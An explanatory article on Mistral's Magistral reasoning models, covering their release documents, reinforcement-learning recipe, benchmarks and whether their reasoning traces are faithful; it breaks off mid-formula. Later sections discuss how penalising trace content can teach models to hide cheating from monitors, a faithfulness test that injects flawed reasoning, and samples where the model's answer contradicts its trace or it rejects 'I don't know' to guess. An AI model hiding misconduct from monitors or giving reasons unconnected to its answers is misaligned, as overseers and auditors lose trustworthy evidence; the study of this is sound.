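# Mistral's Magistral Reasoning Models: The June 2025 Technical Report and Model Cards

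## The release and its documents

Magistral is a pair of language models that the Paris company Mistral AI released on 10 June 2025. They were the company's first reasoning models, which write out a long working before they answer. Mistral AI, which also runs a chat assistant called Le Chat, had more than $1 billion in funding by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI debuts new Magistral series of reasoning LLMs* (2025). Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025) attributes the company's success to publishing models openly and being neither American nor Chinese.

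The smaller model, Magistral Small, has 24 billion parameters, and anyone may download it under the Apache 2.0 licence. Mistral built it on Mistral Small 3.1, a general model from March 2025. Magistral Medium is stronger and proprietary, and Mistral gave no parameter count for it. Mistral built it on Mistral Medium 3, which Mistral AI's *Changelog* dates to 7 May, about five weeks before the release. On release day, customers could use Magistral Medium only as a preview, in Le Chat or through Mistral's API, which lets other software send text to a model and get text back. Both models' full names end in 2506, for June 2025, and Mistral later called them version 1.0.

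### Reasoning models before Magistral

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An ordinary chatbot starts answering a question at once. A reasoning model has had extra training that makes it write out its working first, often over thousands of tokens, so it can try an approach, find the mistake and start over. This working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Magistral puts it between an opening and a closing tag so that the software around the model can show, hide or discard it. Producing the extra text takes computing power. Axios explained that companies were willing to use that power because the returns from building ever larger models were shrinking.

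In 2024, OpenAI showed with o1 how much a model's results on hard problems could improve with longer reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 in January 2025 and described how it had trained the model. *Magistral* (Rastogi et al., 2025), the technical report on Mistral's models, calls that description "seminal" and credits it with crucial insights into reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and is adjusted to favour the attempts that passed. The report's main results table compares Mistral's models only with DeepSeek's.

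Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. By then, public collections of R1's reasoning traces had made this an easy way to teach a model to reason. Rastogi and colleagues stress that they did not use distillation for Medium, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. They trained Small on Medium's outputs, then gave it a round of reinforcement learning.

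Magistral Small is an open-weights model, which means anyone can download, run and modify it. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Companies usually publish them with a model card, a short document on the model's use, performance and limits.

### What Mistral published

Mistral AI's *Magistral* (2025), the announcement on the company's website, is written for buyers. It has a handful of headline scores, a speed comparison with ChatGPT and a list of industries that might use the product. Mistral offers these industries, which include law, finance, healthcare and government, reasoning they can trace and audit. It also recommends the model for storytelling. Much of the page is about speed, and Mistral said a feature called Flash Answers would let Medium produce tokens up to ten times as fast as most competitors. At the end, Mistral lists Medium as already available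 on Amazon SageMaker, with IBM, Microsoft and Google's cloud services to follow, and invites companies that want it on their own premises to contact the sales team.

The technical report, written for researchers, has the same title as the announcement but little else in common with it. Rastogi and colleagues, who comprise 19 core contributors and a much longer list of others, give the training objective as a formula and describe the rules by which a program scored each answer, the arrangement of the computers, and the filtering of the training problems. They report experiments on smaller models as well as the final results, and they include two ideas that failed. The report is by far the fullest account of either model, and the only one from which another laboratory could try to repeat the work.

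Mistral AI's card for developers who want to run Small, *Magistral Small 1.0*, is on Hugging Face, a site where many makers of open models publish them. Most of the card covers settings, compatible software and sample code. It also lists 24 languages and gives four benchmark scores for each of the two models. Mistral AI says Small fits on a single RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, or a MacBook with 32 GB of memory "once quantized", meaning that its weights are stored with less precision to shrink the file.

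Mistral supplied such a file with a separate card, *Magistral-Small-2506 (gguf)*. GGUF is a file format for running models on ordinary computers. Mistral says in the card's first line that it has little experience with the format, and it asks for bug reports. The compressed version cannot call functions, which is how a model operates outside tools. The card has no benchmark scores for the compressed weights. Mistral refers readers to the main card for results and suggests three questions to try, one of which is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Simon Willison ran this version and reported in *Magistral*, a post on his software blog, that it was a 25 GB download. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so keeping the promise about the single graphics card requires either tighter compression than Mistral supplied or some use of the computer's main memory.

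The last documents are very short documentation pages for customers of Mistral's own service and a help page for ordinary users of Le Chat. The documentation page for Small, Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.0* (2025), contains a one-sentence description, a release date, a context length, a retirement date, a replacement and a grid of features. The help page, Mistral AI's *Think mode*, explains that the mode runs on Magistral and displays the model's thought process as it goes.

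Mistral published no Hugging Face card for Magistral Medium, whose weights were not available there. A table in the company's summer 2025 documentation lists the model as its "first frontier-class reasoning model", available by API, with 40,000 tokens. Mistral AI's *Models Overview* also has an entry for Magistral Medium 1.0, and the documentation site has a page for it under "Model Cards", but such pages are only a few lines long. On the company's legal site, Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.0* covers that model "and subsequent versions". It lists 3.0, 3.1 and 3.5 but omits Magistral Medium, which Mistral built on 3.0. For more information about Magistral Medium, readers have to rely on the technical report and the four scores in Magistral Small's card.

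### What a user may change, and what Mistral controls

Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, lets people use, alter and redistribute the model, including commercially, provided they keep the licence and its notices and mark the files they have changed. Mistral cannot withdraw this permission. In the announcement, Mistral AI invited others to "examine, modify and build upon" the model, and cited ether0 and DeepHermes 3 as projects built on its earlier open models.

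The system prompt, a block of instructions that the model reads before the user's question, is the easiest part to change. Magistral's default prompt tells the model to draft its thoughts and then write a summary, both in the language of the question. Mistral AI highly recommends keeping this prompt for the best results but says users can edit it. Users of the compressed version of the model can replace it with a single command-line option. Users can also choose whether to keep earlier reasoning traces in a long conversation or remove them after each answer.

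Changing the weights takes more work than changing the prompt, but it can also alter behavior that the prompt doesn't affect. Developers can do this by fine-tuning Small, which means training it further on new examples. Small's Hugging Face page lists 15 fine-tuned versions, three adapters (small sets of extra weights), one merge with another model and 24 compressed versions. Mistral cannot correct or recall any of these.

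Mistral AI calls Magistral Small both "open-source" and "open-weight" in its announcement. "Open-weight" is more accurate, because only the weights were released. Rastogi and colleagues describe the final training sets of 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems, but without the data itself, outsiders can examine the finished model and cannot rerun its training.

Mistral decides which version of Magistral Medium answers requests, what it costs and when the service ends, but customers control some of how they use it. Mistral AI's developer guide describes an API setting that opts out of the default system prompt, and the API returns the reasoning trace as a separate "thinking" block that customers can handle as they choose. A company with a special contract could get closer access to the weights, under strict conditions. Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms*, which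 are general and do not mention Magistral, require such customers to keep the weights confidential and to report any leak immediately.

The word "preview", which the announcement did not define, also left Mistral some freedom. Under Mistral's current *Model lifecycle policy*, a public preview may change without notice and may never become a finished product. If Mistral worked the same way in June 2025, customers could not know whether the model behind the API was still the one scored in the report.

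### Where the documents disagree

Rastogi and colleagues name the base of Magistral Small as "Mistral Small 3" in their report, but both Hugging Face cards list it as Mistral Small 3.1. These are different models, from January and March 2025. The cards are probably right, because the report's section on images describes the starting model as able to process images, which Mistral's Small models could do only from 3.1. "Small 3" seems to be loose shorthand for the family.

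Context length is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take in at once, including the question, the working and the answer. Mistral AI gives 128,000 tokens for Small but recommends a maximum of 40,000 because performance might degrade beyond that. It calls the larger figure "supported but untested" for the compressed version, and lists only 40,000 on the documentation page. The lower figure is safer for planning. Rastogi and colleagues capped output at 40,000 tokens in their tests of competition mathematics and one programming benchmark, and at 32,000 in all other tests, so the reported scores provide no evidence about longer workings.

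A smaller mismatch concerns the system prompt. In the card for Small, Mistral AI presents its default prompt as the one from reinforcement learning, but the two cannot be quite the same. The card's prompt forbids the model ever to put a result in a box, the frame that LaTeX can draw around a final answer, although the sample answer at the foot of the card is boxed. The prompt printed in the report contains no such ban, and during training Rastogi and colleagues gave a mathematical answer no reward unless it was boxed. Anyone reproducing the training conditions should copy the prompt from the report.

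### What became of the models

Mistral followed version 1.0 with version 1.1 of both models on 24 July 2025. In *Magistral-Small-2507*, the model card for the new Small, Mistral AI reports about the same performance, tidier formatting and a lower risk of "infinite generation loops", a fault that 1.0 evidently had. API customers who requested the latest Magistral Medium without naming a version were soon switched to 1.1 automatically. Version 1.2, released in September, added image input.

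Mistral AI set 30 November 2025 as the date for retiring Small 1.0 from its service, with Small 1.2 as the replacement. Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.1* (2025) lists the same date for Small 1.1. Mistral AI includes Medium 1.0 in a list of models that are either deprecated, meaning they still work but have an end date, or retired, meaning requests to them fail. The list does not show which models are in which group or give dates. Mistral AI's *Magistral Small 1.2* (2025) lists a deprecation date of 30 April 2026, and Mistral AI's *Magistral Medium 1.2* (2025) lists 22 May 2026.

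| Version | Released | End on Mistral's service | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small 1.0 | 10 June 2025 | Retirement 30 November 2025 | Magistral Small 1.2 |
| Small 1.1 | 24 July 2025 | Retirement 30 November 2025 | Magistral Small 1.2 |
| Small 1.2 | 17 September 2025 | Deprecation 30 April 2026 | Mistral Small 4 |
| Medium 1.0 | 10 June 2025 | On the legacy list, no date | None given |
| Medium 1.1 | 24 July 2025 | On the legacy list, no date | None given |
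| Medium 1.2 | 17 September 2025 | Deprecation 22 May 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 |

The final replacements, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, are general models in which reasoning is a setting. Mistral AI tells developers that setting the effort to high returns a full reasoning trace before the answer, while setting it to none omits the trace. Mistral Large 4, whose weights the company opened in October 2026, has three such levels, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. Medium 3.5 also has open weights, so people can download the successor to the proprietary Magistral model.

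Anyone with a copy of Magistral Small 1.0 can still run it after Mistral retires the model. Once Mistral switches off Magistral Medium 1.0, however, outsiders without a private installation can no longer run it or check its published scores.

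## How the models were trained and what the experiments found

Mistral trained both models mainly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, using mathematics and programming problems. The algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers published in 2024. Rastogi and colleagues made five changes to it and described each in enough detail for others to copy or test.

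### How GRPO works

In GRPO, the model generates several answers to the same problem, picking each token partly at random so that the answers differ. A program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and subtracts the group's average reward to get that answer's advantage. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and the tokens of below-average answers less likely. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, called the critic, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need a critic because it uses the group average instead.

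Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the model takes a bad step and still reaches the right result, training reinforces the bad step along with the rest.

In Mistral's final version, training maximises this quantity:

$$
\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i,t}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\Big)\right]
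$$

L is the total number of tokens in the group's answers. Each token t in answer i contributes one term, and Â_i is the answer's normalised advantage. The ratio ρ is the probability the model now gives a token divided by the probability it gave when it generated the answer. The clip function keeps this ratio between a lower and an upper bound. Once a token's probability has moved past the bound in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not increase the objective, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. 𝔼 is the average over problems and groups.

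### What Mistral changed

Standard GRPO also subtracts a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. Mistral removed the penalty because the model moved far from the reference even with it, and running the second copy took computing power. Rastogi and colleagues describe the penalty as helping to maintain "alignment with the initial model", by which they mean closeness to the starting model, not safe or well-intentioned behaviour. However, the penalty might also have preserved any refusals the starting model had learned, and they report no safety tests after training.

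Mistral also changed how it weights answers of different lengths. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by that answer's length, so a token in a 10,000-token answer has a tenth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. Mistral divides by the total length of all answers in the group, which gives every token equal weight.

The original formula also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which inflates small differences in groups where nearly all the answers score the same. Mistral subtracts only the group's average reward, then normalises the advantages across the whole minibatch, the set of answers used for one update.

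Mistral made the upper clipping bound looser than the lower one, following an open training recipe named DAPO. A token with a 90% probability can rise by a ratio of at most 1.11, so the upper bound only restrains tokens that started out less likely. Loosening it lets rare steps become more common. Mistral kept ε_high, which controls this bound, between 0.26 and 0.28 for Medium and at 0.3 for Small. Finally, it dropped every group in which all the rewards were equal, because the advantages in such a group are all zero, which leaves nothing to learn from.

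Some of these choices probably mattered little. Rastogi and colleagues compared three ways of normalising advantages and found no significant difference in scores or answer length. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that normalisation and loss averaging mainly affected how fast a model approached its performance ceiling. The clipping formula mattered more, and two newer alternatives reached a clearly higher ceiling than DAPO's. Their full recipe also performed better than Magistral's, but they compared the two on their own models and data, so the result is evidence about Magistral's recipe more than about the finished models.

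### The rewards, and one group worked through

A response must open with a thinking tag, contain exactly one pair of these tags, and put its answer in a box for mathematics or a code block for programming. If it fails any of these conditions, it gets a reward of 0. Otherwise, it gets 0.1 and is then graded.

A correct answer adds 0.9 to the reward. In mathematics, a program compares the boxed result with the reference answer and accepts different ways of writing the same expression. In programming, it runs the code on 20 randomly chosen tests, all of which must pass. A response earns another 0.1 if the problem, the working and the answer are all in the same language. A response close to the maximum length loses up to 0.1, in proportion to how far it runs into the final stretch before the limit.

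Suppose the model writes four responses to one problem, all comfortably short. Their average reward is 0.575.

| Response | Format | Correctness | Language | Reward | Raw advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, one language | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 | +0.525 |
| Correct, mixed languages | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.0 | +0.425 |
| Wrong, well formed, one language | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.375 |
| Broken format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.575 |

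Training still strongly reinforces the mixed-language response, because the reward for a correct answer is nine times the bonus for consistent language. The language bonus has its clearest effect when every answer is correct. If three responses score 1.1 and one scores 1.0, the lower-scoring one has a raw advantage of −0.075 and the others have +0.025 each.

This second group also shows what the change in normalisation does. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the original formula does, would turn −0.075 into −1.73 but give the broken response in the table only −1.19. The model would then be penalised more for switching language in a correct answer than for producing something unusable. Normalising over a large minibatch keeps the penalty for switching language small.

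An "I don't know" in the right format earns a reward of 0.2, the same as a wrong guess, so guessing does not lower the reward. In one of the report's sample outputs, Magistral Medium was asked about a photograph of a crinkled leaf, and the options included "I don't know and I don't want to guess". The model dismissed that option as invalid and picked a cause. The rewards did not discourage this behaviour, but a single sample cannot show that they produced it.

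### The problems and the machinery

Mistral started with 699,000 mathematics problems. It removed incomplete problems, proofs and multi-part questions, which a program cannot easily check, leaving 501,000. Filtering by difficulty cut these to 38,000.

Mistral filtered the problems by difficulty in two passes. In the first, an older general model, Mistral Large 2, tried each problem 16 times, and Mistral removed the problems it never solved or nearly always solved. Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest by reinforcement learning, then used this stronger model to reassess the difficulty of the entire original set. A single pass with the weaker model would have discarded many hard problems as impossible. Mistral also removed problems where most of the model's answers agreed with one another but contradicted the reference answer, assuming that the reference was wrong. This removes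 problems with wrong reference answers, but it must also remove some with correct ones that the model consistently got wrong.

The 35,000 programming problems came from contests. Mistral ran known solutions against the available tests, corrected tests when the solutions agreed on a different answer, and generated tests for problems that had none. It duplicated some problems to ask for solutions in both Python and C++. A program can check the answers to all this material, which is rarely true of the legal, financial and medical work that Mistral advertised. Rastogi and colleagues report no benchmarks specific to those fields.

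Three sets of workers ran the training: generators wrote answers, verifiers scored them, and trainers updated the weights. The longest answers can take five times as long as the shortest, so waiting for a full batch would leave processors idle. Mistral therefore kept the generators running continuously. The trainers sent them new weights in under five seconds, and the generators continued their unfinished answers with those weights. The start of a long answer could therefore come from an older version of the model than its end.

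*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of mid-answer update on a 7-billion-parameter model with 128 GPUs. The model reached the same rewards about twice as fast as with a conventional system that alternates between writing answers and training. Khatri and colleagues, who list Magistral among the users of this technique, also found that it saved computing time with little change to the model's final performance ceiling. In Mistral's own tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, batch size made little difference, but rewards were lower when a batch was split into more than two successive updates. Mistral made one update per batch for the final models.

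### Two routes to a reasoning model

Magistral Medium began as Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, a finished chat model. Rastogi and colleagues describe its reinforcement learning as "from scratch", meaning without any reasoning traces to imitate. Mistral trained it in stages, removing problems the model had fully solved and adding harder ones as it improved. Mistral also twice raised the response length at which the penalty began, from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000.

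Mistral first trained Magistral Small by supervised fine-tuning on example responses. It collected correct traces from Magistral Medium's training run, leaving out the short ones from the early steps and favouring harder problems. It added Medium's answers to prompts from two public collections, OpenThoughts and the code part of OpenR1. A further 10% of the examples were general instructions, to preserve the model's other skills. After four passes over the data, Mistral chose the version that did best on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and trained it further by reinforcement learning.

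AIME 2024 slightly favors Small because Mistral used it to pick the model's starting point, so AIME 2025 is a less biased test.

### How much the models improved

The AIME benchmark has 30 questions a year. Rastogi and colleagues had each model answer every question 64 times. They reported pass@1, the average accuracy of single answers, and maj@64, the accuracy of the most common answer among the 64. The table gives pass@1 for AIME. All scores are percentages from 2025. R1-Zero is the version of DeepSeek's model that, like Medium, had no reasoning traces to imitate.

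| Benchmark | Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral Medium | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.2 | 64.9 | – | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.0 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.6 | 70.8 | 73.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 29.1 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 28.9 | 47.1 | – | 53.3 |
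| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 4.4 | 9.0 | – | 8.6 |

The score on AIME 2024 rose by 46.8 percentage points, which Rastogi and colleagues describe as an improvement of "nearly 50%". In relative terms, the score almost tripled. The score on AIME 2025 rose by 43.7 points, which suggests that the gain did not depend on the model having seen the 2024 questions. Magistral Medium scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower on translated versions of AIME 2024 than on the English version.

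Mistral AI also highlighted Medium's maj@64 score of 90.0 in its announcement. That score comes from a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question, while a Le Chat user gets an answer from a single attempt.

For the 24-billion-parameter model, Rastogi and colleagues compared fine-tuning on Medium's traces, reinforcement learning alone, and the combination that became Magistral Small.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning only | Both (Magistral Small) |
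|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2024, maj@64 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025, pass@1 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| AIME 2025, maj@64 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

The combination gave the best single answers on most tests. But its majority vote over 64 answers (maj@64) scored 83.3 on AIME 2024, below the 90.0 from fine-tuning alone, so the extra training made individual answers more reliable without helping the vote. That gap is only two of the test's 30 questions, and the two versions tied on maj@64 on AIME 2025, so the difference is too little evidence for a general conclusion.

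DeepSeek had reported that small models learn more from a larger model's traces (distillation) than from reinforcement learning alone. Rastogi and colleagues say their results contradict this, but the results do so only partly. Reinforcement learning alone did better on GPQA and about equally well on AIME 2024, but clearly worse on AIME 2025 and on programming. They have better evidence that reinforcement learning still helps a small model after distillation. They report a gain of more than five points "across various benchmarks", but among the published pass@1 and accuracy scores, only those on the two AIME tests rose by that much.

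As of late 2026, the leading models answer nearly every AIME question correctly, so these figures are useful for comparing Magistral with models of its time.

### What carried over, and what failed

To see whether reasoning skills transfer between subjects, Mistral trained one 24-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone and another on programming alone. Both started at 32.2 on AIME 2024 and 22.7 on LiveCodeBench. Mathematics training raised the programming score to 38.3, about three quarters of the gain from programming training. Programming training raised the AIME score to 49.7, compared with 62.5 for mathematics training.

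Part of what transfers may be a tendency to write longer outputs. Rastogi and colleagues took the saved versions of a model from one training run, found the two main directions in which its weights had moved, and shifted the final weights along them. For average output lengths between 1,500 and 8,000 tokens, the reward rose with the logarithm of length, so each doubling added roughly the same amount. This is strong evidence that length and reward are linked, but weaker evidence that length caused the improvement, because shifting the weights can change more than length.

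Scores on image tests also improved, although the training contained no images. Medium gained 5 points, to 70%, on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with pictures, and 12 points, to 52.1%, on a harder version that presents the question itself as an image. The largest gains came on scientific questions that need reasoning in text. Scores on Mistral's internal tests barely changed, going from 86.8 to 87.4 for following instructions and from 87.2 to 87.4 for calling functions.

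Mistral tried replacing the all-or-nothing reward for code with credit for the fraction of tests passed, so that fewer groups would end in a tie. Training then discarded a third as much data, but after 250 steps the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench and its answers had lengthened more slowly. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that partial credit rewarded wrong solutions. They also tried a bonus for varied output. With the same bonus setting, variety fell on mathematics problems but grew uncontrollably on a mixture of mathematics and code, so they went back to adjusting the upper clipping bound.

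### The comparison with DeepSeek

The January version of R1 beat Magistral Medium on six of the seven benchmarks that both companies reported, all except Humanity's Last Exam. R1 was trained on reasoning examples before its reinforcement learning, so R1-Zero, which was not, is the fairer comparison for Mistral's method. Medium and R1-Zero came out even, with Medium ahead on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench and behind on MATH-500 and GPQA.

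The comparison was already out of date for buyers, because DeepSeek had released an improved R1, numbered 0528, less than two weeks earlier. The new version scored 87.5 on AIME 2025. The Decoder's *Mistral launches Europe's first reasoning model Magistral but lags behind competitors* placed Magistral roughly level with the January R1 and well behind R1-0528, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and called the choice of an outdated rival "a bit odd". Another news article, *Mistral releases a pair of AI reasoning models*, judged that Magistral did not look like "an especially competitive release", since Medium trailed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on GPQA and AIME. Both judgements are fair to the product, but the older R1 was still the sensible reference for a research report, because DeepSeek had published results with and without the initial reasoning examples.

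### Whether Mistral distilled from DeepSeek

As a side experiment, Rastogi and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral Medium 3 on about 1.3 million responses written by DeepSeek's R1, taken from OpenThoughts and OpenR1, then applied reinforcement learning with their hardest problems. Reinforcement learning added more than 10 points on AIME 2025 and 5 on LiveCodeBench, though GPQA fell from 72.9 to 71.0. The resulting model was about as good as R1 at mathematics and code. They state that they did not train Magistral Medium this way. For Magistral Small, they took prompts from the same public collections but had Magistral Medium write the responses.

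In August 2025, a former employee accused Mistral of secretly distilling its latest language model from DeepSeek and presenting it as a success of reinforcement learning, according to OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025). This source is weak because it is an AI-written summary with neither supporting evidence nor a reply from Mistral. It does not identify the model as Magistral, and it appears in a database of AI incidents with a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

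The published scores fit Mistral's account. Magistral Medium was five to seven points behind R1 on AIME and LiveCodeBench, while the model from the side experiment was about level with R1. Mistral Medium 3 scored only 26.8 on AIME 2024 before the training began, so it had probably not absorbed many of R1's methods by then. But scores cannot prove where a model learned something, and Mistral's denial covers only the reasoning stage. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* records that the company provides no information about its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the starting models had learned from other companies' outputs.

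A newer test could help with Small. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure the likelihood a model assigns to a suspected teacher's text, then subtract the likelihood assigned by an earlier model from the same family. An unusually large increase for one teacher points to distillation. In controlled experiments with a single teacher, they identified the right one almost every time. They have not published a result for Magistral, but Magistral Small, Mistral Small 3.1 and R1 are all available to download, so anyone with enough computing power could run the test. The method's accuracy is less certain for a model that had reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, as Small did. Testing Medium would require its token probabilities, and Mistral never released its weights.

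## Whether the reasoning can be traced, and in which languages

In the announcement, Mistral AI told professionals in law, finance, healthcare and government that "every conclusion can be traced back through its logical steps". It said this would meet compliance requirements and make Magistral auditable in high-stakes work, but it did not name the requirements or describe any test of the claim.

Simon Willison guessed that this meant the traces were shown unredacted. He found it interesting that Mistral was trying to make that a selling point for business clients. His guess fits the product, since Le Chat displays the trace and the API returns it.

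An auditor needs a trace that is visible, written in a language the auditor can read, and faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and its trace cites the applicant's income, but the deciding factor was the applicant's postcode. An auditor can read the whole trace and still come away with the wrong reason. Mistral made the traces visible and trained the models to keep them readable, but it published no test of whether they were faithful.

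### Keeping the trace in the user's language

Rastogi and colleagues describe reasoning in the user's language as a core design principle. In their early experiments without a language rule, reinforcement learning often produced responses that mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. They considered this mixing undesirable for users, although the text was coherent.

To prevent this, Mistral translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. When scoring a response, a program removed mathematical notation and code from the problem, the trace and the answer, then used a fastText classifier to identify the language of each. The response earned the language bonus only if all three were in the same language.

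Magistral's reward gives a language bonus only when the model reasons and answers in the language of the question. If a user asks in French and the model reasons and answers entirely in English, the response earns no bonus, even though it doesn't mix languages. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a case study on Japanese, describes the reward's goal as suppressing language mixing, not installing a specific reasoning language, which is true in the sense that Mistral favoured no single language.

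Rastogi and colleagues report that the trained model followed the user's language closely, with "minimal code-switching", but don't say how often it switched languages. The classifier is also a fairly coarse check, because it gives a whole trace one label and can miss a few stray foreign words.

### Scores by language

Mistral tested Magistral Medium on AIME 2024 in English and in the six languages it had used for the translated training problems. The model reasoned and answered in the language of the question throughout.

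| Language | AIME 2024, pass@1 (%) | Points below English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.6 | – |
| Spanish | 69.3 | 4.3 |
| French | 68.5 | 5.1 |
| German | 66.8 | 6.8 |
| Italian | 66.7 | 6.9 |
| Russian | 65.0 | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 63.7 | 9.9 |

The gaps amount to between one and three of the test's 30 questions. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that constraining the language of reasoning might have caused them, but also say that the base model's scores fell by a roughly similar amount. That would mean Mistral Medium 3 already did worse on translated questions before this training, so the constraint may not be the cause. They don't publish the base model's scores by language. They also don't report how Magistral does when it reads a question in Chinese and reasons in English, which would be the most direct test of the constraint.

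In its announcement, Mistral recommends Magistral for eight languages, the seven in the table plus Arabic. The announcement includes a picture of an Arabic conversation in Le Chat, but Mistral published no Arabic score and did not translate its training problems into Arabic. On the Magistral Small card, Mistral lists 24 languages, 17 of which have no published score for either model. The scores in the table are for Medium, and Mistral published no scores by language for Small.

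Rastogi and colleagues observed that the model could write traces "in arbitrary languages". That shows some transfer beyond the training languages, but a model that can write in Nepali or Farsi may not reason as well in those languages as in English. Competition mathematics also depends far less on language than a legal question in Italian would, because much of the working is notation.

### What training checked in the trace

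The rewards covered the trace's tags and language and the length of the whole response, but not whether the trace's steps were valid or led to the answer. The program checked correctness using only the text after the closing tag. If the steps lead to 12 but the box contains 15, the response still earns the full reward for correctness when 15 is the reference answer. Training can then reinforce the whole trace, including the steps that led to 12.

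Mistral also selected Medium's traces for Small's training by whether their answers were correct, so the training data could include traces that reached a correct answer through faulty steps.

This scheme did not reward faithfulness, so a model could earn the full reward with a trace that had little to do with its answer. A trace may still be partly faithful, because writing out the working can help a model reach the right answer, and an answer that depends on the working is at least partly explained by it.

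The scheme has an advantage for monitoring, in which a person or another program reads traces for signs of misconduct, because nothing directly pushed Magistral to make its reasoning look acceptable. If a developer penalises a model whenever its trace mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it, and the monitor loses its best evidence. Some researchers therefore want developers to keep judgements about a trace's content out of the reward.

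Monitoring also requires less of a trace than Mistral's claim does. In its review of earlier work, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can remain informative even when they are not fully faithful. A monitor can catch much misconduct if misconduct usually leaves signs in the trace, but an auditor who has been promised an explanation of every conclusion needs the trace to be right each time.

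Rastogi and colleagues do not present their choice as a safety measure, and they did influence the trace through the language bonus, which discouraged the model's tendency to mix languages. Medium also started as a finished chat model, so its traces may be more presentable because of that earlier training.

### Two of Mistral's own samples

The technical report ends with three image questions and Magistral Medium's full responses. Rastogi and colleagues include them to illustrate that the model applies its long reasoning to images. In one response, the reasoning trace clearly does not match the answer.

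The question shows a ray of light passing through three media, and the task is to compare the speeds of light in them (v1, v2 and v3). The trace starts well. Light bends towards the normal (the line perpendicular to the surface) when it slows down. In the trace, the ray bends towards the normal on entering medium 2, so v1 > v2, and away from it on entering medium 3, so v3 > v2. This leaves v1 and v3 to compare.

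Here the model makes an invalid inference. It uses the ray's bend away from the normal between media 2 and 3 to conclude that light travels faster in medium 3 than in medium 1. That bend only shows how the speeds in media 2 and 3 compare. To rank media 1 and 3, the model would have to compare the ray's angles in those two media.

The model nevertheless concludes that v3 > v1 > v2, which is option E. It then copies out all five options, with E listed correctly, but identifies A as the match and gives A as its final answer. Option A is v1 > v2 > v3, which contradicts the statement in the trace that light is faster in medium 3 than in medium 2.

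A reader who checks the trace can see that its steps do not lead to A, whether or not A is correct. This is a benefit of making the trace visible, but nothing in the trace explains why the model chose A.

In another sample, the crinkled-leaf question, the model rules out bacteria, fungi and water moulds because their usual symptoms do not match the picture. It then dismisses "I don't know and I don't want to guess" as invalid, giving as its reason that its task is to determine the cause. That leaves only a physiological condition.

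The summary after the trace includes the symptoms and the three kinds of pathogen, but omits that the model considered declining to guess and ruled it out without weighing how certain it was. A reader would learn this only from the trace.

In the remaining sample, about hydrogen bonds, the trace and the answer agree. The three samples show that Magistral's answer can contradict its trace, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because there are too few of them and Mistral chose which ones to publish.

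### A controlled test of Magistral Small

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested the June 2025 version of Magistral Small and 11 other open models. They assembled 7,186 problems in seven subjects. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote plausible but flawed reasoning that led to a particular wrong answer.

Each model attempted every problem twice, the first time normally. The second time, the researchers inserted the flawed reasoning just after the opening thinking tag, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They then used o3 to identify which answer each part of the response supported. They scored only the cases in which the inserted reasoning contradicted the model's conclusion in the normal run.

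Their definition of reasoning faithfulness (RF) combines three conditions:

$$
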